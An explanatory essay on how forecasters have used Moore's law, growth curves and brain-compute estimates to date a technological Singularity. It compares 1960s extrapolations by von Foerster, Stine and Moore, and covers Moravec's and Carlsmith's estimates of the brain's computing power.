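# Moore's law and accelerating information technology as evidence for the date of a Singularity

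## How a hardware trend is turned into a date

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Since the 1980s, several writers have tried to date it by projecting past improvements in computers into the future. Their usual evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubles at a regular interval, at first every year and later about every two years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on the hardware trend. The Australian writer Damien Broderick wrote the first book on the subject, *The Spike* (1997), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much wider public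 with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). These writers reach different dates by much the same reasoning.

### The argument in five claims

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) wrote this reasoning out as premises to find its weak point. In the version they attributed to Vinge and others, hardware improvement delivers cheap processing power beyond that of the human brain within several decades, the software for human-level AI probably follows within two more decades, and so human-level AI probably exists before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), uses the example of cheap human-level processors by 2040, allows thirty years for the software, and adds a last step to an "intelligence explosion" by 2070. Nobody had measured how long the software would take, and the two allowances for it differ by ten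 years.

Their opening premise packs several things together. Unpacked, the argument has five claims:

1. Some measure of computing has grown at a steady rate (the trend).
2. It will keep growing at that rate for as long as the forecast needs (the continuation).
3. A machine with a certain amount of computing power could do what a human brain does (the brain threshold).
4. Once such hardware is cheap, people will soon work out how to make it intelligent (the software step).
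5. Human-level machines will set off runaway change (the runaway step).

Only the trend is a measurement. If it continues, simple arithmetic gives the date when hardware reaches the brain threshold. The software step adds a delay, and the runaway step is the reason to call the result a Singularity rather than a very powerful computer.

### Reading the date off the graph

A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years (five doublings), about 1,000-fold in twenty and about a million-fold in forty. On ordinary graph paper the curve looks flat for most of its length and then seems to shoot upward, but where it seems to turn depends only on the scale of the vertical axis. If the axis is extended to cover larger values, the bend moves to a later year.

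Forecasters prefer a semi-log plot, which has an ordinary time axis and a vertical axis on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. To get a date, the forecaster draws a horizontal line at the computing power of a brain, extends the trend line, and reads off the year where the two cross. The wait is D × log₂(B/H), where D is the doubling time, B is the brain's computing power and H is that of today's machine.

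The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap between computers and the brain, so even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date relatively little. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. A ten-millionfold difference between the estimates therefore moves the date by less than half a century. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes every wait in proportion. If doubling takes three years instead of two, the waits become about 30 and 100 years.

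All of this assumes that the line stays straight, and a straight stretch of data is poor evidence that it will. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which starts exponentially, slows and levels off. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the standard equation, dx/dt = r(K − x)x, where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, r sets the speed and K is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, K − x is almost equal to K, so x grows roughly in proportion to its size, which is exponential growth.

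If an S-curve has a ceiling 1,000 times its starting level and an early doubling time of two years, after ten years it is only about 3 percent below the pure exponential, a gap too small to see on a semi-log plot. After twenty years it is at half the exponential's value, and after twenty-four at a fifth. Someone fitting the first ten years of data could not tell the two curves apart or locate the ceiling. Extending the trend therefore requires evidence from outside the graph, such as knowledge of what physically limits a chip.

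### From hardware to intelligence

Critics of the hardware argument usually attack its assumptions about software. The philosopher David Chalmers, while defending the wider idea of a Singularity, judged in *The Singularity* (2010) that the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI was finding the right algorithms, and that hardware extrapolation was therefore a poor guide to dates. Vinge had partly conceded the point in 1993. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain.

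*Why early singularities are softer* reports that faster hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that in many domains the link between hardware and performance was weak and better software often brought larger improvements. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence.

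That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because intelligence has no agreed scale. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating system. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A billionfold gain in hardware that produces a steady climb in Elo can therefore seem disappointing or impressive, depending on the measure.

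The length of the software delay affects how sudden a Singularity would be, as well as when it would happen. If the software arrives as soon as the hardware permits, the first human-level AI will need one of the largest machines in existence, and little computing power will be left to run more copies. If it arrives twenty years later and hardware doubles every two years, there will be about 1,000 times as much hardware as one copy needs. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". They concluded that an early Singularity should be fairly gradual and a late one sudden, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual.

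### The runaway step

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway change in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument does not depend on a trend line, though he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

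The argument for explosive self-improvement also needs a reason to think that the gains stay large, which Good's passage does not supply. If the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before, the improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Thorstad (2024) makes the general objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the case for explosive self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

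Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and which is more closely connected to Moore's law. If computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, human designers produce a doubling every two calendar years. If computers do the designing instead, the first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes only one because the designers now work twice as fast, and later doublings take six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so the speed passes every finite level within four years. Either explosion could happen without the other, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, and vice versa, though Chalmers notes that the two would work well together.

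The difference between the two regimes is a difference of one exponent. Let x be computing speed. With human designers, speed grows in proportion to itself:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k a constant, and x doubles every 0.69/k years forever. It gets very large, but at every date it is finite. When the designers themselves run at speed x, the growth rate picks up another factor of x:

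dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

This growth is hyperbolic, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x₀), when the denominator reaches zero. Getting from x to 2x takes 1/(2kx) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With x₀ = 1 and k = ¼, the equation reproduces Solomonoff's sequence, which the table compares with an exponential that starts with the same doubling time of two years.

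| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |

If a quantity grows at a rate proportional to a fixed power of itself, any power above 1 takes it to infinity at a finite date. Sandberg finds that models with increasing returns of this kind generally produce such dates. The dates vary considerably with the inputs, however. In Solomonoff's full model, money buys machine researchers, and those researchers speed up the hardware. Cutting the spending to a hundredth moves the infinite point from under five years after human-level AI to more than twenty-one.

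Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg treats the infinite point as a sign that some factor outside the model must take over before then, and what matters is whether the curve fits well up to that moment. Ord raises a more damaging objection. Every design cycle takes some time, since each new generation of chips has to be manufactured. If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each makes a finite improvement, so x stays finite however large the improvements are. Growth could still be faster than any exponential, but x can become infinite at a finite date only if the cycle time shrinks toward zero.

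### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word in the literature, which fall mainly into three groups.

For Vinge the Singularity is a limit to prediction, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier. In Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 paraphrase, von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge insisted on superhuman intelligence, on the grounds that people cannot foresee what minds better than their own will do. They can foresee some of it, since a weak chess player who cannot guess a champion's next move can still guess who will win. A Singularity in Vinge's sense requires the brain threshold, the software step, and enough of the runaway step to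 get machines past the human level, but the feedback need not continue after that. The trend and its continuation are needed only to set the date.

Chalmers regards the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "Singularity". It requires the full runaway step and a machine of at least human level to start from, however that machine came about. Good's argument would apply just as well if someone found the right algorithm tomorrow on modest hardware, so here too the hardware claims only supply a year.

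The remaining meaning of "Singularity" is a near-vertical rate of change, the one Broderick's title refers to. Dating it requires a stronger trend than Moore's law, one in which the doubling time itself shrinks, and the assumption that this trend will continue. If the data already show the doubling time shrinking, the argument doesn't need the brain threshold or the software step. Otherwise, the runaway step must make the trend accelerate later.

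Writers often switch between these meanings and can contradict themselves as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts the strong forms of both other views. The forecast is worthless if such minds are unpredictable, and the old doubling time no longer holds if they speed up their own development.

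Exponential hardware growth does not by itself produce a limit to prediction, an intelligence explosion or a vertical curve. It is about the easiest kind of growth to predict. Its equation, dx/dt = kx, has no term for a designer that gets better at designing, so it does not describe an intelligence explosion. The curve never becomes vertical, because the quantity multiplies by the same factor every decade. No year on it stands out until someone marks an estimate of the brain's computing power on the graph. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares this growth with a savings account at 1 percent interest, which also grows exponentially and takes about seventy years to double. Computing power, at the 60 percent a year that the post gives for Moore's law, doubles in about eighteen months. The practical difference is enormous, but both follow the same equation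 with different values of k.

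## Three extrapolations of the 1960s: population, speed and transistors

Three forecasts published between November 1960 and April 1965 extended a curve of past growth to a stated year. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cybernetician at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026. The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine projected that the speed of vehicles would approach infinity in 1982. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that a chip would hold 65,000 components in 1975. Moore's forecast came true, and most Singularity dates are based on the trend he projected. The population and speed forecasts failed, although the population formula was more accurate than professional demographers' forecasts for years.

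### Infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster's team collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The bracket is the time left until "doomsday", and as it shrinks to zero, N goes to infinity. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, close to von Foerster's birthday on the 13th, a Friday in 2026. The paper, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, was therefore titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Its margin for the date was 5.5 years either way.

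Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula is almost a plain hyperbola, like the curve of Solomonoff's speed explosion, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The authors had reason to expect this because people can cooperate, while fruit flies in a bottle crowd one another until their numbers level off. As Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) summarizes the idea, larger populations cooperate better, and better cooperation makes them grow faster.

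| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

Accounts of when the formula failed differ by three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population began to fall behind around 1993, but the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts it within a few years of the formula's publication.

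Separating the size of the population from its growth rate resolves most of the disagreement. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.6 percent in 1963. The actual rate peaked that year at about 2.3 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), so population was above the formula's curve and the gap was widening. But the formula required the growth rate to keep rising and to reach 2.3 percent in late 1983, by which time the actual rate had been declining for twenty years. Because of the lead from the 1960s, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was holding until about 1993, thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

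The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the formula's record in *Science* in October 2026 and found that during those years it "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", as quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Those projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

The trend ended when people began to have fewer children, a change the equation could not represent because its only variable was the number of people. For much of the twentieth century, better food, sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics had cut death rates while families stayed large, as El Periódico de Ceuta's *El fin del mundo del 13 de noviembre de 2026* explains. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes the later decline in births to easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the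 growth of cities. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

A longer record also makes hyperbolic growth look less like a general law of history. Plotting 1/N instead of N turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when N would become infinite. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used this method on data up to 2023 and found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits the years from 1700 to 2000. The data depart from that line after 2000, and before 1700 the line is about four times less steep. The pattern that the Illinois team attributed to two thousand years of history therefore held for about three hundred.

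Yakovenko replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This forecast may also be wrong. Popular Science put the population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, though the two figures may come from different data series. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster took his own date. According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he had trained as a magician and never broke character. When *Science* sent him a letter about the paper, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that the paper was really about self-regulation. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted society to keep its population steady by deliberate control,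 which they thought would require halving the birth rate. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, though not through central control.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the hyperbolic growth of population to technological feedback, in which more people produce more technology and technology supports more people. On this view, the slowdown of the 1960s "cancelled" an approaching singularity, and AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. The argument depends on how closely research output follows the number of researchers, which a population curve cannot show.

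### Near-infinite speed in 1982

Stine had good reason to distrust cautious forecasts. Shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, I. M. Levitt, the director of the Fels Planetarium, predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. Stine, who was more optimistic, guessed that a man would orbit the Earth in 1967. Yuri Gagarin did so in April 1961. Stine's essay of the following month was titled *Science Fiction Is Too Conservative*.

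Stine's main example in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* was a graph of the highest speed people had reached. It begins in 30,000 BC with a man who walks at 4 mph and runs at 10. A horse adds a point at 30 mph, and ships reach 40 by 1800. Trains start at 10 mph in 1830 and reach 128 in 1905. Airplanes start at 30 mph in 1903, reach 500 in the late 1930s, pass the speed of sound in 1947 and double it in 1952, after which the graph moves on to rockets.

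Stine saw that each device's speed followed an S-curve, and that by the time one device leveled off, another based on a new idea was overtaking it. He ignored the flat tops and joined the rising parts into one curve, which got steeper with every change of device. The curve bent upward even on semi-log paper, where an exponential is a straight line. He then compressed the time axis as well and reported that the curve still bent upward. It became vertical in 1982, when crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds".

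The curve had already yielded one successful prediction. According to Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. They used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity soon afterward. Sputnik matched the first date almost exactly, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959. Stine is the only source here for the 1953 prediction, but if he reported it correctly, they did very well. They were predicting four years ahead, and engineers already had rockets and knew how to build bigger ones.

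Extrapolating twenty-one years ahead from 1961, however, relied on the steep end of the graph, which depended almost entirely on one change of machine, from airplane to satellite. On Stine's figures, top speed rose about tenfold in the 47 years between the 128 mph train and the Mach 2 airplane (roughly 1,300 mph), then another thirteenfold in five years, to the 17,500 mph of a satellite. Unlike the airplanes, the satellite had no pilot. If the last point is Gagarin's flight instead, the same jump takes nine years. Any smooth curve through points like these has to turn sharply upward, and the year in which it becomes vertical depends heavily on the last few points.

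Joining devices in this way also assumes that a faster successor will always arrive, and sooner each time. The history of trains and airplanes does not guarantee that. Stine admitted that he had "no idea how we are going to achieve near-infinite speed", but he took the curve as evidence that somebody would find a way, and concluded that a major breakthrough must be due within a few years. This reasoning is backward, because the extrapolation depended on the case for a new kind of engine, and his only evidence for one was the curve.

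No engine could have met the forecast, because no vehicle can travel faster than light, which moves at about 670 million mph. Physicists had known of this limit for half a century. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph, or about 1/27,000 of the speed of light, on their return from the Moon in 1969, and nobody had traveled faster by the end of 1982.

Stine claimed that his other curves all became vertical before 2000 too. One implied that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the entire Sun generates. In that year the Sun's output was tens of trillions of times the power used by all of humanity. Another implied that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. The oldest of those people are still in their mid-twenties, so the claim is technically still open, but life expectancy rose only gradually through the year when it was supposed to become unlimited.

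He also expected computers to have four billion circuits by 1970, his estimate for the brain, and he asked whether such machines would think. Computers kept improving quickly, but four billion components would have taken four million chips at the 1,000 components per chip that Moore later forecast for 1970.

Gregory Sullivan recommended the essay to a mailing list of futurists in 1996 as containing many of the key ideas behind the Singularity. The same post (Sullivan 1996, in *PREDICTION*) presents the essay as a warning about naive extrapolation, a failing that Broderick also discussed in *The Spike*.

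### 65,000 components in 1975

Moore based his forecast on much less data. In an internal paper at Fairchild, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The magazine *Electronics* published an edited version of the paper on 19 April 1965.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, rather than the largest number that anyone could fit. A package and its piece of silicon cost about the same whether they hold ten components or twenty, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But a more complicated chip is more likely to contain a fault, so the manufacturer has to throw more chips away. Past some point, this waste outweighs the savings and the cost per component rises.

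A simplified example shows where that point comes from. Suppose every chip costs the same to make, each component has a 2 percent chance of being faulty, and a single fault ruins the chip. With 10 components per chip, about 82 of every 100 chips work, and together they hold about 820 components. With 50 per chip, about 36 work, but they hold about 1,820. With 150 per chip, about 5 work, and the total falls to about 720. The cost per working component is lowest when the number of components on a chip is roughly one divided by the chance of a fault, which is 50 here. If the chance of a fault falls to 0.1 percent, that number rises to about 1,000.

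These are the numbers Moore gave for the real industry. In 1965, the chips with the lowest cost per component had about 50 components. He expected them to have about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. The number of components had doubled roughly every year. Sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 65,536 in 1975, which he rounded to 65,000.

He then checked whether anything stood in the way. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million to the square inch. At that spacing 65,000 components would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and the usual silicon wafer was at least an inch across. He saw no fundamental limit on the share of chips that worked, only engineering that nobody yet had a financial reason to do. Heat looked more worrying, because a full-sized computer squeezed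 into the volume of its components would glow. But a chip is flat, so every component is close to a surface that can be cooled, and smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area. (Engineers later called this relationship Dennard scaling, and its end in the 2000s was part of the slowdown in chip improvement.)

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, could compare the forecast with the result. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the number of components had doubled approximately every year, and he divided the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors:

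| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Equivalent doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000 | 16 |

"Cleverness" meant wasting less of the chip's surface. Wiring and the insulating gaps between components took up much of the area on early chips, and designers had steadily filled that area with working parts.

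By 1975 chips had little unused space left to fill, and Moore thought cleverer design might provide another factor of four at most. Chips could still get larger, and lines could shrink for years before the size of atoms or the charge on the electron became a limit. Larger chips and finer lines had together supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that growth in the number of components per chip would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

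In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but his 1975 graph showed the most complex chips on sale, and its highest point was a memory device. This change affects any calculation of the doubling time. An Intel Pentium processor had nearly 5 million transistors in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum, which is a doubling every 3.2 years from the 65,000 components of 1975. But processors are less dense than memory chips. The doubling time is 2.1 years, close to Moore's revised rate, if the Pentium is compared with Intel's 8080 processor of 1974, which had about 5,000 transistors.

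### How the forecast became a plan

Chip makers came to treat Moore's line as a schedule. The Computer History Museum calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that challenged engineers to make the breakthroughs needed to stay on it. A company that expected its competitors to double the number of components on their chips in two years had to plan to do the same or lose its customers.

The schedule also helped companies coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new printing equipment, chemicals and design software, which come from different companies, and none of them gains much by being ready two years before the others. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a shared roadmap of what each part of the process would have to achieve and when, and this grew into an international roadmap by the end of the decade. A supplier could then invest in a machine for chips that nobody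 yet knew how to make, with some confidence that the other suppliers would be ready too. Since the roadmaps' targets came largely from the past trend, meeting them made the trend look even more regular.

To the extent that the industry chose its pace, the straight line is weaker evidence of a natural law of technology, because it also reflects how much companies were willing to spend to keep up. Moore expressed a similar reservation in 1975, when he expected defects to keep falling as long as reducing them was worth the cost. A roadmap can speed up companies' progress only within the limits of what is physically possible.

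The other two forecasts were also meant to influence the future. The Air Force officers drew their speed curve to win support for space flight, and von Foerster's team hoped to frighten people into having fewer children. But no group of suppliers was ready to build the next kind of engine after the rocket, and population growth slowed for reasons that had little to do with the team's paper in *Science*.

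### Why Moore's line held

Only Moore's forecast could have come true as stated. He predicted a large but finite number of components per chip, and his 1965 paper showed that they would fit on the silicon then available using existing methods. Von Foerster's formula predicted more people than the Earth could hold, and Stine's curve predicted speeds faster than light.

Moore also knew what produced his trend, so he could examine its causes as well as the graph. This let him announce a slowdown in 1975, before it showed up in the data. The Illinois team also had a mechanism, cooperation, but it explained only why more people might survive, not how many children they would want. Nautilus reports that Birchenall thinks the team mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BC who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected today's population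 by the year 1000. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he urges the same caution about forecasts of AI progress.

Moore's short horizon also helped, even though it was long relative to his data. He projected five years of data eleven years ahead, while von Foerster's team projected almost two thousand years of data 69 years ahead, an extension of less than 4 percent. How much could change before the forecast date mattered more than the length of the record, despite the usual rule that a long record supports a longer forecast. In eleven years, chip makers mostly had to improve processes they already used, but 69 years was enough for two generations to change how many children they had. The demographer Peter McDonald puts the limit for predicting fertility at about ten years, according to IBTimes UK.

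Moore called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason why the yearly doubling should not last "at least ten years". Vinge's 1993 forecast depended on fast hardware growth continuing for up to thirty years.

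## Matching computers to the brain, 1983 to 1998

Moore forecast only how many components a chip would hold. To forecast when a machine will think, a forecaster must also estimate the computing power needed to match the brain and choose a price at which a machine that powerful counts as available. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on both from the 1970s onward. Vinge used Moravec's hardware trend, and Solomonoff put a date on his own speed explosion.

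### The retina as a yardstick

Nobody can count the operations of a whole brain, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, picked a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do, counted the instructions the computers needed, and scaled up to the whole brain.

He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers run from it to the brain, and each carries signals about edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina handles roughly ten such images a second. Robot vision programs did a comparable job on video, using about 100 computer instructions for each edge or movement they detected. In MIPS (millions of instructions per second), that makes:

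1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole brain comes to:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Scaling by volume instead of neuron count makes Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain 100 times larger. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Moravec had used neuron counts in the 1980s, but switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004). Their larger size is a reason to expect more computation per neuron, but nobody had shown that computation grows in proportion to size.

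Moravec's estimate also assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one-tenth or one-three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

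### From computing power to a year

The largest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. But such machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that on one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000.

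His graph of computing speed per $1,000 went back to 1900 and curved upward even on a semi-log plot. Speed rose a thousandfold by 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be 12 months by the late 1990s.

Moravec gave 500 MIPS as the power available to a single AI program in 1998. If $1,000 bought about that much, the gap to the brain was 200,000-fold, or 17.6 doublings. Doubling every year would close the gap around 2016, every 18 months in 2024, and every two years in 2033. Moravec predicted the 2020s, which fits an average doubling time of 15 to 21 months and allows for some slowdown from yearly doubling.

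Moravec argued that the trend could continue for another three decades, noting that engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were approaching 3 micrometers, they warned of excess heat, interference between wires and wavelengths of light too long to print anything finer. Progress then sped up, because solutions already in research laboratories became worth paying for. He expected existing methods to last another decade and quantum devices, which work better as they shrink, to take over gradually. The earlier false alarms are a good reason to distrust any particular warning, but they don't show that a new technology will always be ready when an old one reaches its limits.

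Moravec had been making such forecasts for a quarter of a century, and his own history of them shows how much they depend on the choice of machine.

| Forecast made | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
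| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer | 2020s |

Moravec's first two dates assumed crash programs on the scale of the Apollo project or the nuclear weapons laboratories, and nobody funded one. He may have been more optimistic at the time than he remembered. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from 1978, he thought electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years. Between the mid-1980s and 1998, he made the target 100 times harder by requiring ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price. The date hardly moved, because computing costs had fallen faster than he expected.

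### How wrong the brain figure could be

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later consulted more than 30 experts on the same question for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He summarized the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He counts in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications, which are close enough to Moravec's instructions for a rough comparison.

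Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thought the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is toward the lower end of this range.

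The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 doublings, or about 27 years if computing power doubles every two years. Compared with Moravec's figure, a requirement of 10¹³ would make the date about 7 years earlier, and 10¹⁷ would make it about 20 years later.

Carlsmith doubted the retina method partly because the retina does more than find edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adjust to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. It could be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether it is based on neurons, synapses, mass or energy use. This range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain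 using Moravec's retina figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using the neural networks. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take more than half a century to get from the lowest of these estimates to the highest. Carlsmith treated the high figures as weak evidence, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

Carlsmith was also estimating something slightly different from Moravec. A count based on the brain gives an amount of computing that should be sufficient with the right software. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. The brain estimate cannot establish the earliest date at which a machine could match a person, because a more efficient program might need less computing.

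### Vinge's window

Vinge's first published piece on the Singularity was an opinion column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, quoted in the science-fiction dictionary entry *Singularity*, he predicted that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own. In 1993 he was more specific, writing that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

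The essay gives no calculation for the window, but it does include a similar range of dates for hardware. Most participants in the 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec's estimate at the time that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. The overlap is a difficulty for Vinge because he expected intelligent machines to arrive only after hardware was well past the brain's level. If hardware reached that level in 2025, his window would leave five years for further hardware growth and for the software.

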